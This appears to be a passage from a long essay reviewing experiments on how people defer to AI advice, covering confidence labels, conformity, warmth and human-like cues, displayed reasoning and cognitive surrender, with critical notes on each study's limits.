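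The second experiment replaced the general reputation with a separate label for each answer: near certain, likely, or no better than chance. People followed the more confident answers more. When they had seen a picture only briefly, they relied more on the near-certain answers but not on the others. These labels were false too, because answers with each label were still right half the time. In the third experiment the labels were true, and people who had seen a picture only briefly relied more on both the likely and the near-certain answers. The AI no longer seemed more reliable than the human.

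People thus responded to an AI's apparent ability much as they responded to a person's, and they relied on the AI more where they were weaker themselves. This is a sensible habit, and it will help Ruth if her chatbot's expressions of confidence are accurate, but it will mislead her if the chatbot sounds equally sure about disc surgery and her friend's business. The participants in the first two experiments weren't careless, since they followed the only information they had about their partner's ability, but that information was false.

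### Counting dots and interpreting pictures

Riva's team compared humans and machines more directly, by showing both sources at once. In the first study, 156 people saw images of between 138 and 288 white dots for seven seconds, too briefly to count them. They then saw two estimates, one labelled as a human's and the other as an AI's. One estimate was always 15% too high and the other 15% too low, so neither source was more accurate, and the researchers switched which source overestimated for half the participants.

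Participants' own estimates ended up slightly closer to the AI's than to the human's. The average gap, as a fraction of the participant's estimate, was 0.26 for the AI and 0.31 for the human. When asked which source had been more accurate, 121 of the 156 participants chose the AI. The influence lasted into a final round without advice, where people who had seen the AI overestimate gave higher numbers than those who had seen it underestimate. This suggests they had changed their minds and weren't just going along with the AI.

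The second study used dreamlike pictures from a card game. An AI and a human each offered a concept, such as "serenity" or "freedom", and 102 participants rated which fitted the picture better. This time they moved closer to the human, again only slightly. Riva and colleagues attribute both results to perceived expertise, arguing that people think machines are better at counting and humans at finding meaning. The second study provides weaker evidence for this. In it, 45 people thought the human more informative, 29 the AI and 28 neither, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants may simply have preferred to agree with a human on a matter of taste.

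The researchers acknowledge that if perceived expertise explains the preference for humans on subjective questions, that preference could disappear as machines improve. Their participants had never used a modern chatbot, and someone who has spent a year discussing poems with one may no longer think that people are better suited to interpreting a picture.

### Openly labelled machines

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) tested whether people conform when they know the others are machines. In 2022, 72 students at Heidelberg University answered 23 general-knowledge questions and gave their opinions on six statements about economic policy. They then responded to every item again after seeing the answers of three bots. The instructions clearly said these were bots, but each bot had a nickname and a computer-generated face.

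On the factual questions, the average conformity score was 63.4%. A student's score was the share of possible switches to the bots' answer that they made, minus the share of possible switches away from it that they made. On the opinion questions, students moved 22.9% of the way to the bots' position, measured with a ratio of the same form as the weight of advice. Students who had known fewer answers in the first round conformed more, as one would expect if they were using the bots for information.

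The researchers regard the shift in opinions as mainly normative because an opinion has no correct answer. That doesn't quite follow, since a student unsure about tax policy might take three matching answers as a sign that she has missed something. The researchers also halved the time per question in the second round, which may have encouraged copying, and had no comparison group with human players. Participants may not have kept the label in mind either, since about 90% didn't call the others in their group bots when asked afterwards to describe them.

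Three AIs that agree may seem more reliable than one. Tsuchiya and Baba gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs on tasks such as predicting someone's income from a short profile. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much, while a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Each AI was right 70% of the time, only slightly more often than people working alone. The AIs were decision trees taken from one larger model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. Ruth would face the same problem if she asked a second chatbot about her back and it had been trained on much the same text as the first.

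A single machine can also lead people to change many of their answers. Schreuter and her colleagues gave 163 people an online quiz with an assistant that never confirmed their first answer or pointed them to the correct one. Participants changed 19.4% of their answers when the assistant wrote its comments, 23.1% when it spoke in a robotic voice and 30.0% when it had a human voice. Only the difference between the human voice and text was statistically significant. The assistant gave the same information in each version, so the voice itself seems to have had an effect, but the study didn't measure whether it made the assistant seem friendlier or more knowledgeable. No group saw each question twice without comments, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts unrelated to the assistant.

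### Rules set by a machine

Informational conformity can't explain why someone would obey a pointless rule. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), 977 people in the United States were each shown 20 coins worth ten cents apiece. One coin vanished every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds, so obeying it cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it didn't harm anyone.

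When told that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% of participants obeyed it, compared with 63.9% when told that another participant in the online pool had chosen it. People who felt closer to the rule setter, whether human or machine, adjusted their behaviour more to what they thought others did and approved of. The researchers measured this closeness but didn't vary it, so it may not have caused the greater adjustment.

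Participants received both ChatGPT's rule and the human's through the instructions of a university experiment, so they may have been obeying the experimenters, or following rules out of habit, without granting ChatGPT any authority of its own. Still, knowing that a machine had written the rule didn't make them noticeably more willing to break it. The same may be true when a hospital or an employer passes on an AI's instructions.

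### Aversion and appreciation

Many other studies have found that people resist advice from machines. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, which *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes as rejecting an algorithm's recommendations more readily than equivalent human advice, especially after seeing it make a mistake. One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so a single error seems to show that the system is broken, while they attribute a person's error to a bad day. Other studies have found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, mostly on analytical tasks.

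*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and others, tries to reconcile the two. It covers 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). People tended to prefer AI only when it seemed more capable than humans *and* the task didn't seem to need a personal approach. They preferred it for forecasting a product's sales, for example, but often wanted a human doctor to look for skin cancer even when the AI was more accurate, because they felt a doctor would consider their particular circumstances. According to a separate MIT Sloan account, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study's setting. The analysis uses these ratings in place of the participants' own beliefs, which may have been different.

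Belief in superior ability is therefore not enough to make people prefer a machine. This is a problem for Rosenberg's prediction that people will defer blindly once AI is clearly smarter than they are. It would also lead us to expect Ruth to be reluctant to ask a chatbot about her job and her back, because both are very personal. *Me vs. the machine?* found such reluctance among people asked whose advice they would prefer on ten topics. On a scale where 50 meant no preference and 100 a strong preference for a human, the average was about 63. People leaned towards AI only for technology and software, and leaned furthest towards humans for dating and relationships.

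Yet tens of thousands of people in Anthropic's sample asked Claude what they should do with their lives. They had chosen to use a chatbot, so they were probably less averse than most. But the chatbot may also have removed the reason for the aversion. People in the older studies typically imagined an algorithm that would treat them like everyone else, whereas Ruth's chatbot asks about her circumstances and remembers her father's illness. If that makes her feel that it takes her individuality into account, its social manner will have removed a source of aversion that ability alone could not. This is speculation, but the two halves of the argument about autonomy could depend on each other in this way.

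Preferences also don't always predict behaviour. In an experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person, but agreed with both equally often. Ruth might hesitate over the chatbot's advice, tell a friend she would rather trust her surgeon, and postpone the operation anyway.

### Where the belief in superiority comes from

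People sometimes have good reason to believe that a machine knows better, as when a chatbot has already found an error in their tax return. But the belief can also be unfounded. Allan's team gave a machine its reputation with one false sentence, and most of Riva's participants believed in the AI's accuracy although its estimates were as wrong as the human's. The belief can also come from a company's image. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a study of retirement investments in which people's use of an AI's advice depended on how trustworthy and expert they thought the firm behind it was.

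In one of the pilot studies for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026), 331 people in the UK read a short text reporting either that experts expect AI to become far more intelligent than any human or that experts think it could never become smart in the way people are. They then rated the AI of the near future from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | After reading that AI will never match humans | After reading that AI will surpass humans |
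|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4.21 | 6.13 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.26 | 3.80 |
| Morality | 2.57 | 3.20 |
| Danger | 4.05 | 5.08 |

The story of superiority made AI seem both more trustworthy and more dangerous. In another pilot, people read about a fictional system, OmegaAI, that either had or had not impressed scientists with a vaccine design. Success raised the trust rating from 3.10 to 4.63. It also raised the morality rating, although designing a vaccine isn't evidence of good values. Neither study included a group that read no story, so the pessimistic text may account for part of the gap by lowering ratings. Myers and Everett also measured opinions in these studies, not whether anyone took advice. Still, their participants inferred good values from technical ability, which Ruth has reason to avoid doing.

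The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks the word "superhuman" encourages such leaps. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she objects to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's use of the term for systems that outperform humans on a vast array of tasks. She argues that being superhuman means having human powers and more, which is why nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning people. Because AI systems lack feeling, empathy and moral understanding, she says, calling them superhuman implies that these qualities aren't part of what makes humans valuable. She fears that people who accept this will come to see themselves as slow, faulty machines and value their own agency and autonomy less.

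Vallor's point about the word "superhuman" doesn't depend on whether machines have an inner life, which is contested. Using the word only for a stated task answers part of her point, but this protects careful readers most. Someone who sees "superhuman AI" in a headline may take it as a claim of general superiority, and the OmegaAI results make that worry plausible. However, Vallor offers no evidence that the word makes people value their own judgement less, and changing it wouldn't remove real differences in ability.

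### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots now show users something that looks like their reasoning. Before answering, a model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and the user may see these steps, a summary of them or just a label such as "analysing". Writing the steps can make the answer more accurate, but studies have found that the steps don't always reflect how the model reached it.

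Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that showing reasoning steps contributes to deference, but not by itself. Steps that read like human deliberation make a system look like a mind that could make judgements for us. But people don't defer to everyone who can reason, and few would let a random person calculate a drug dose. They defer when they believe someone or something is more expert, more accurate or better informed than they are. Lack and colleagues call anthropomorphism the "vehicle" for deference, and say that perceived authority and superiority drive it.

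Lack and his co-authors think much of AI's perceived superiority is undeserved. They say John McCarthy promoted the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s partly for its marketing appeal. They also cite a systematic review of studies claiming that AI had outperformed clinicians, which found that very few had a design that could support the claim. The review shows that claims of superiority spread through medicine before there was good evidence for them, though it covered an earlier generation of medical systems and doesn't show that today's strongest models are inferior. Lack and his co-authors also warn of a "fallacy of composition", in which people infer from a system's success on a narrow task that it is competent at all related tasks. A system that is good at finding pneumonia on chest scans may still miss a rarer disease.

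They present an argument, not an experiment, and describe the evidence from general use as largely anecdotal. The medical studies they cite fit parts of their argument. In one, an AI's explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, explanations written by a language model made lay people more inclined to rely on the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its errors. As in Allan's experiments, people who knew less relied more on the machine.

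Riva's dot-counting study is harder for Lack and colleagues to explain. Its participants saw only a number next to the letters "AI", with no voice, face or display of reasoning, and they still followed it more than they followed a human. Lack and colleagues could reply that people trust a dot counter as an instrument, like a calculator, and not as an authority. Their argument would then apply mainly to questions that call for judgement, such as whether Ruth should leave her firm. To test it, researchers would have to use questions of that kind and vary separately whether the system shows its reasoning and how able it seems. If the argument is right, showing the reasoning should increase deference substantially when people think the system is superior, and hardly at all when they don't.

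## Whether human-like behaviour adds to deference

Suppose two versions of Ruth's chatbot give her identical advice about her back. One is kind and asks after her father, and the other writes like a reference book. If she would follow the kind one more readily, its manner adds to her deference beyond what its medical knowledge explains. Ruth can't meet both versions for the first time, so researchers randomly assign many people to one or the other and compare the groups.

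Such an experiment should keep the advice the same and vary how able the system seems separately from how friendly it is. Otherwise, if a voice made the machine sound better informed, researchers could mistake its effect for a purely social one. The experiment should also record what people do as well as what they say. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws the usual distinction between trust, which is an attitude towards a system, and reliance, which is a choice. One often changes without the other. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) describe a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it had an AI label, but the label didn't change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

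### How human-like cues change people's ratings

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately, instructing it to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each. The 58 participants each had 18 exchanges with the chatbot, then rated it on seven-point scales. Going from minimal to maximal warmth made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more human-like, while competence made no detectable difference. Trust depended mostly on competence, which raised it by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 for warmth.

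The experiment also bears on the claim that social cues and ability have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Kadambi and colleagues found no sign of this, as warmth added about as much trust to an incompetent chatbot as to a competent one. But their most competent chatbot was good rather than superhuman, and nobody told participants that it surpassed human experts. The less competent versions also gave worse answers, which gave people an obvious reason to trust them less. The researchers collected only ratings, not measures of behaviour.

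Nearly all of the extra trust came from raising warmth from minimal to medium. Raising it further to maximal made no detectable difference, so people may trust a polite chatbot about as much as an effusive one.

Speech seems to matter more than whether a machine calls itself "I". In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people in the United States interact with an imitation language model. It replied either in text alone or in text with speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". People found it more human-like and rated its information as more accurate when it used speech. The word "I" raised accuracy ratings and reduced perceived risk in only one of the contexts tested.

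In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the same two manipulations on 1,530 participants from four generations. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human-like, trusted it less and thought its answers less accurate than older participants did. This roughly fits Heyselaar's novelty explanation, since the youngest participants grew up with talking devices. But speech raised the ratings of all four generations alike, whereas a novelty effect should have been weakest among those most used to such devices. The system's use of "I" again had no general effect.

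The result for speech also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of a machine's manner from those of its ability. If a voice makes information seem more accurate, this social cue works partly by changing what people believe about the machine's competence. That could explain why people in the online quiz by Schreuter and her colleagues changed more answers in response to an assistant with a human voice than to one that wrote the same comments.

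Other cues make a machine seem more human-like without making people trust it more. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight combinations of human-like features, which reliably changed how human-like an agent seemed but produced no direct differences in trust. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied only what people heard about language models. They randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch a five-minute video presenting the models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models, with an average rating of 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. But people trusted the models' outputs more after the tool video (4.77) than after the companion video (4.31). Trust in the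 group without a video fell in between, so it isn't clear whether the tool video raised trust or the companion video lowered it.

A single trust score may also hide what people trust a machine to do. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, asked 270 Reddit users whether an assistant seemed able, whether it seemed principled, and whether it seemed to have their interests at heart. People who found the assistant more intelligent rated it higher on all three. With perceived intelligence held constant, people who saw it as more human-like were more inclined to think it meant well, but not reliably more inclined to think it able or principled. This correlation doesn't show that human-likeness caused the belief in good intentions. If it did, being more human-like could make Ruth's chatbot seem to care about her without making it seem to know more medicine, and she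 might stop asking whose interests its career advice serves.

Mao and colleagues also randomly varied whether the assistant gave a brief reason for its output, and giving one did not reliably make it seem more intelligent. This is slight evidence against Lack and his co-authors' idea that displayed reasoning makes a system look like a mind, though a short note beside a Reddit post is much less impressive than pages of apparent deliberation.

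### Attributing a mind and taking advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, compared beliefs about a machine's mind with behaviour. Their 410 US participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could switch. The choices came from people who had taken the test earlier, so they were right about 62% of the time, as often as the participants. Participants switched 58% of the time when the advice conflicted with their own answer. They also rated how capable ChatGPT was of consciousness and of 20 other mental states, half related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and half to experience, such as happiness and fear.

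People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, and those who attributed more experience to it took its advice slightly less often. Attributing consciousness to ChatGPT was very weakly negatively correlated with taking its advice (−0.10). By the researchers' analysis, the data were roughly 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. But participants who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. The researchers would probably have concluded that believing in machine consciousness makes people rely on machines if they had used only a questionnaire.

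Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine with emotions to be volatile or biased. People who attribute feelings to ChatGPT may also differ in other ways. Frequent users of companion apps, for example, thought ChatGPT was more conscious and took less of its advice. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it didn't randomly assign people's beliefs. It also used questions that an adviser's feelings wouldn't help answer. Someone who wants to know the population of Colombia doesn't need an adviser who understands disappointment, but Ruth might want one when deciding whether to leave colleagues of eleven years. The researchers expect that perceived emotions could matter more for advice on relationships or mental health.

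### Experiments that measured decisions

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) randomly varied an AI assistant's manner and measured what people decided. The study asked 407 people in the UK whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a new flood barrier in a fictional city. Participants then questioned the assistant, which used the same arguments with everyone to claim that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. The tailored version explained the arguments through analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Afterwards, participants decided again and rated their confidence in the experts again, from 0 to 100.

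| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plainest assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth or tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive, by seven to eight points. The two features interacted, but not in a way that supports the argument about autonomy, because an assistant with both was only about as persuasive as the plain version. Praise or personal references alone may have looked like attempts to persuade. References to someone's hobbies may also have seemed natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a formal one. Yazan and colleagues tested neither explanation.

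None of this made a detectable difference to decisions. Of the 291 people who had first approved the budget, 166 rejected it after the conversation, at much the same rate whichever assistant they had used. Only 11 of the 116 who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Yazan and colleagues describe this as deferring to an AI over experts. But participants had heard arguments, and some may have been convinced by those rather than by their source. A group that read the same arguments on paper would have helped to separate these two explanations.

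Rahman and colleagues found a different result for tailoring. They asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. In some conversations the AI matched its style to the participant's personality. In others it fitted the emphasis of its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, without changing its recommendation or evidence. Matching the style did not reliably change rankings, but fitting the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2% and moved their rankings towards the AI's. These participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable.

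The content of the tailoring helps to reconcile the two experiments. An analogy from gardening has no bearing on whether a flood budget is too large, whereas an investor's attitude to risk is directly relevant to which stock suits her. The same distinction applies when Ruth's chatbot mentions her father's illness. The illness is a real consideration in her decision if she may have to look after him and the new business would pay her less, but it is a social cue if the chatbot mentions it only to sound caring. The stock experiment gives more reason to expect influence from relevant details than from a caring tone. Such influence isn't necessarily bad for autonomy, but an adviser that selects only the personal details favouring its own recommendation can still mislead.

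The clearest evidence that warmth can affect behaviour comes from *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), an earlier experiment by the flood researchers. In the experiment, 199 people answered six difficult factual questions with a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. They could also search the web or consult other chatbots. The chatbot's warm version gave the same answers as its neutral version but added emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, people's odds of agreeing with it were roughly twice as high with the warm version. A difference that large would arise only about 3% of the time if warmth had no effect.

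The result is suggestive but weak. The estimated effect of warmth was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance, as did the effect across all answers. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy or on whether people checked. The analysis also adjusted for opinions participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answers, such as how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. If warmth changed those opinions, the adjustment could have distorted the estimate. Checking depended much more on the person, with 82 participants consulting ordinary websites for every question and 63 never doing so.

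In a second study, Chen and colleagues tested the behaviour of 604 people. After watching one of the videos or none, participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta, half of whose answers contradicted themselves. Those who had seen language models presented as machines were less likely to rely on the contradictory answers. They may have been more careful because the machine video explained how the models produce text, rather than because it talked less of companionship. The explanation might have helped them notice that a fluent answer can be incoherent.

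### What the null results can exclude

"No detectable effect" can mean that warmth has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. In the flood experiment, among people who had first approved the budget, 86 of the 151 who met a warm assistant switched, compared with 80 of the 140 who met a neutral one, which is 57% in both groups. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 percentage points below zero to about 11 above. The result makes a large effect of warmth implausible in this setting, but is compatible with an effect of five points in either direction.

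To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 57% to 67%, researchers would need about 370 people in each group who initially disagreed with the assistant. To detect a rise to 62%, they would need about 1,500. Detecting an interaction between warmth and perceived superiority takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. Small effects could still matter. If warmth changed three decisions in every hundred, it would change 30,000 decisions among a million people, but neither of the experiments by Yazan's team could reliably have detected that effect.

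People found even the "neutral" chatbots in these experiments moderately warm, rating them on average about 4.5 out of 7 in the flood experiment and 4.8 in the factual quiz. Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth stops adding trust somewhere around the middle of the range, so both experiments may have compared two chatbots that were already warm enough. The results show that more enthusiasm adds little, but testing whether social behaviour makes people defer would require a comparison with a system that has no social manner at all.

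Participants in these studies had no good reason to believe that the machine surpassed human experts. In the population task it was about as accurate as they were, and in the factual quiz it was wrong half the time. So the evidence is against a large general effect of friendliness on deference, but it gives little indication of whether friendliness adds to deference when a machine is superior to human experts and people know it.

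### Effects that one session can miss

The typical participant in the flood experiment finished in about 12 minutes, while Ruth has talked to her chatbot for months. A relationship, and the kind of influence Kelman called identification, may take months to develop. But time could also weaken the effect of a social manner. People may tire of praise, as they tired of the chatbot in the three-week study that Heyselaar cites, or they may learn which answers to doubt.

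Warmth could also affect how often people consult a chatbot, even if it doesn't affect how readily they accept each answer. Suppose someone follows a chatbot's advice 60% of the time whether it is warm or neutral, but consults the warm one ten times a week and the neutral one twice. She would follow the warm chatbot's advice six times a week and the neutral one's about once. An experiment that gives everyone the same number of questions can't detect this effect. Rahman and colleagues asked participants whether they would be willing to use the AI again, and found that neither kind of tailoring made a detectable difference. But willingness stated after one conversation about stocks is a poor guide to habits formed over a year.

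Brief experiments also use questions with little at stake. In the flood study, for example, no participant would have to live in the city. Kadambi and colleagues included conversations about relationships and healthy living, and they conclude that a chatbot's manner had larger effects when the topic was personal. However, none of their direct comparisons between topics remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Keeping the advice identical is also a useful control, but real products don't do this, since training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate.

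### Replacing chatbots with other tools

If conversation itself encourages deference, designers could stop building AI systems as conversation partners. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue that memory, emotional language and phrases such as "I understand" invite people to treat a chatbot as a social actor. A chatbot also usually gives one polished answer, which hides the alternatives, and rarely signals that the user could dispute it. They would prefer sliders, interactive simulations, editors for rules, and specialised tools built into the software people already use, so that users could change the inputs and watch the output change. Users could still make written or spoken requests, but this would no longer be the main way to use AI. They also propose breaking systems into parts users can inspect and replace, designing chatbots that offer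 several perspectives, and supporting such alternatives through public policy.

For Ruth's operation, such a tool might show the likely range of recovery times and let her set how much she minds pain, months away from work and the risk that surgery achieves nothing. She would still decide for herself what matters to her, and she could see how much the recommendation depended on her answers and at what point it changed.

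The experiments on decisions offer little evidence that social cues increase deference. In the flood study, removing warmth and personal references didn't detectably reduce reliance, and it left the assistant at least as persuasive. Participants in the population task had no conversation and saw only the name of a country next to "ChatGPT", but they still switched answers in more than half of the disagreements. People might defer just as much to a system they operate with a slider, if they believe it is cleverer than they are. Perhaps they would defer more if they saw it as an instrument rather than a partner who might be wrong.

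The proposal is more convincing where it would help people to compare and check. A tool that displays alternatives gives Ruth material to reason with, however friendly it is. But this benefit also needs testing, because *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments in which explanations increased reliance without improving decisions, and others in which citations raised trust even when they supported the answer poorly. Sliders also limit what Ruth can express, because the designer decides which considerations get one. She can tell a chatbot that she would feel guilty about leaving her manager, but a career tool may have no slider for that. Ghosh and colleagues accept that conversation helps some people, including language learners and people with certain disabilities, but they object to its becoming the only option.

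*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less drastic change, which is to keep the conversational format but show users several AI personas at once, with different roles. Tsuchiya and Baba found that one dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, which gives some reason to think this could help. It would depend on whether the personas really disagreed, since one model playing a surgeon, an entrepreneur and a friend does not provide independent advice.

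## What consulting an AI does to a person's own reasoning

Ruth might ask her chatbot what a 15% pay cut would do to her monthly budget, then weigh the result against her wish for more say at work. Or she might ask it whether to take the job and follow its answer. She relies on the chatbot both times, but she keeps thinking about the decision herself only in the first case.

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing a limited task to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator, while keeping control of the larger problem. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They add that surrender can be rational, since deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy. But they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

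### Right and wrong answers at random

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

In the first experiment, 359 people each tried to solve seven such puzzles. 121 worked alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Those with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

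| Condition | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence didn't detectably fall among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from it.

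The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, so someone who had already settled on ten cents and then read "ten cents" counts as having followed it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, though it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot did not affect accuracy on those puzzles, opening the chat lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points when the chatbot was wrong and raised it by about 46 when the chatbot was right.

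Shaw and Nave also pooled all the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted 73.2% of these as surrender, because the person gave the chatbot's answer, and 19.7% as offloading, because the person rejected it and solved the puzzle. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one. These labels depend on the answers people gave, not on how they reached them. Someone who thought hard, made the usual mistake and therefore agreed with the chatbot would count as surrendering. The count also leaves out anyone who copied a correct answer without reading the explanation. The experiments therefore show that people often fail to catch a chatbot's errors, but not how often they had stopped thinking.

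People who trusted AI more were more likely to be misled by the chatbot's errors. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test, did better when the chatbot was wrong.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, this limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among time-limited participants who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. With a correct chatbot, they did much better than unhurried people did alone. These participants chose to use the chatbot, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure made people worse at choosing which of the chatbot's answers to follow.

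The third experiment tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything it wrote.

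Even with money and feedback, people still solved only 45.5% of puzzles when the chatbot was available but wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback helped more, because the same people received both.

### The break-even point

These results make it possible to estimate how reliable a chatbot must be before access to it helps people on average. If it is right in a share *p* of cases, the first experiment implies that people with access will solve this percentage of puzzles:

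71.0 × *p* + 31.5 × (1 − *p*)

This equals the 45.8% that people achieved alone when

*p* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36

A chatbot that is right more than about 36% of the time therefore raises average accuracy on this task. The experimental chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, five percentage points more than people without it. Today's strong chatbots, when not given hidden instructions, solve such puzzles almost every time, so if using them does harm here, it must be to something other than average accuracy.

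The calculation assumes that people would open the chat and follow its answers equally often however reliable it was, which is unlikely once they have some experience with it. It also assumes that people would follow the AI's natural mistakes as readily as the planted ones, and that all mistakes are equally bad. In medicine, one serious mistake can outweigh many small improvements.

The break-even point also depends on how well people do alone. For participants with money and feedback in the third experiment, the same formula gives (64.2 − 45.5) / (81.0 − 45.5), or about 53%, compared with 31% for the other group. Ruth's break-even point would be much higher in accounting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gets 95% of tax questions right alone, 98% with a correct chatbot and 80% with a wrong one. The chatbot would then have to be right more than 83% of the time to help her.

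Finally, the formula counts only the answers people give today. It leaves out whether they can tell what they don't know, whether they notice that an adviser is unreliable, and whether they could still solve the problem alone next year. It also can't help decide whether Ruth should leave her firm, because that question has no answer key.

### Losing "I don't know"

Epistemic independence includes suspending judgement when the evidence is too weak. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI weakens this habit. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly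 always got wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the groups that had no money at stake, people with AI gave correct answers about a third as often as people without it (9.2% against 27.5%). Some of them must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, and not only used the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

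In three of the experiments, some people also earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. These people asked for the AI's advice less often and got more answers right when they had access to it, but they still rarely declined to answer. In one experiment, people with AI and money at stake answered 17% of the questions correctly and declined 2%. They lost about six cents per question on average, when saying "I don't know" every time would have cost them nothing. The advice also affected people who hadn't asked for it. When it appeared automatically, people declined 1% of the questions without money at stake and 7% with it, compared with 35% and 39% for people without AI.

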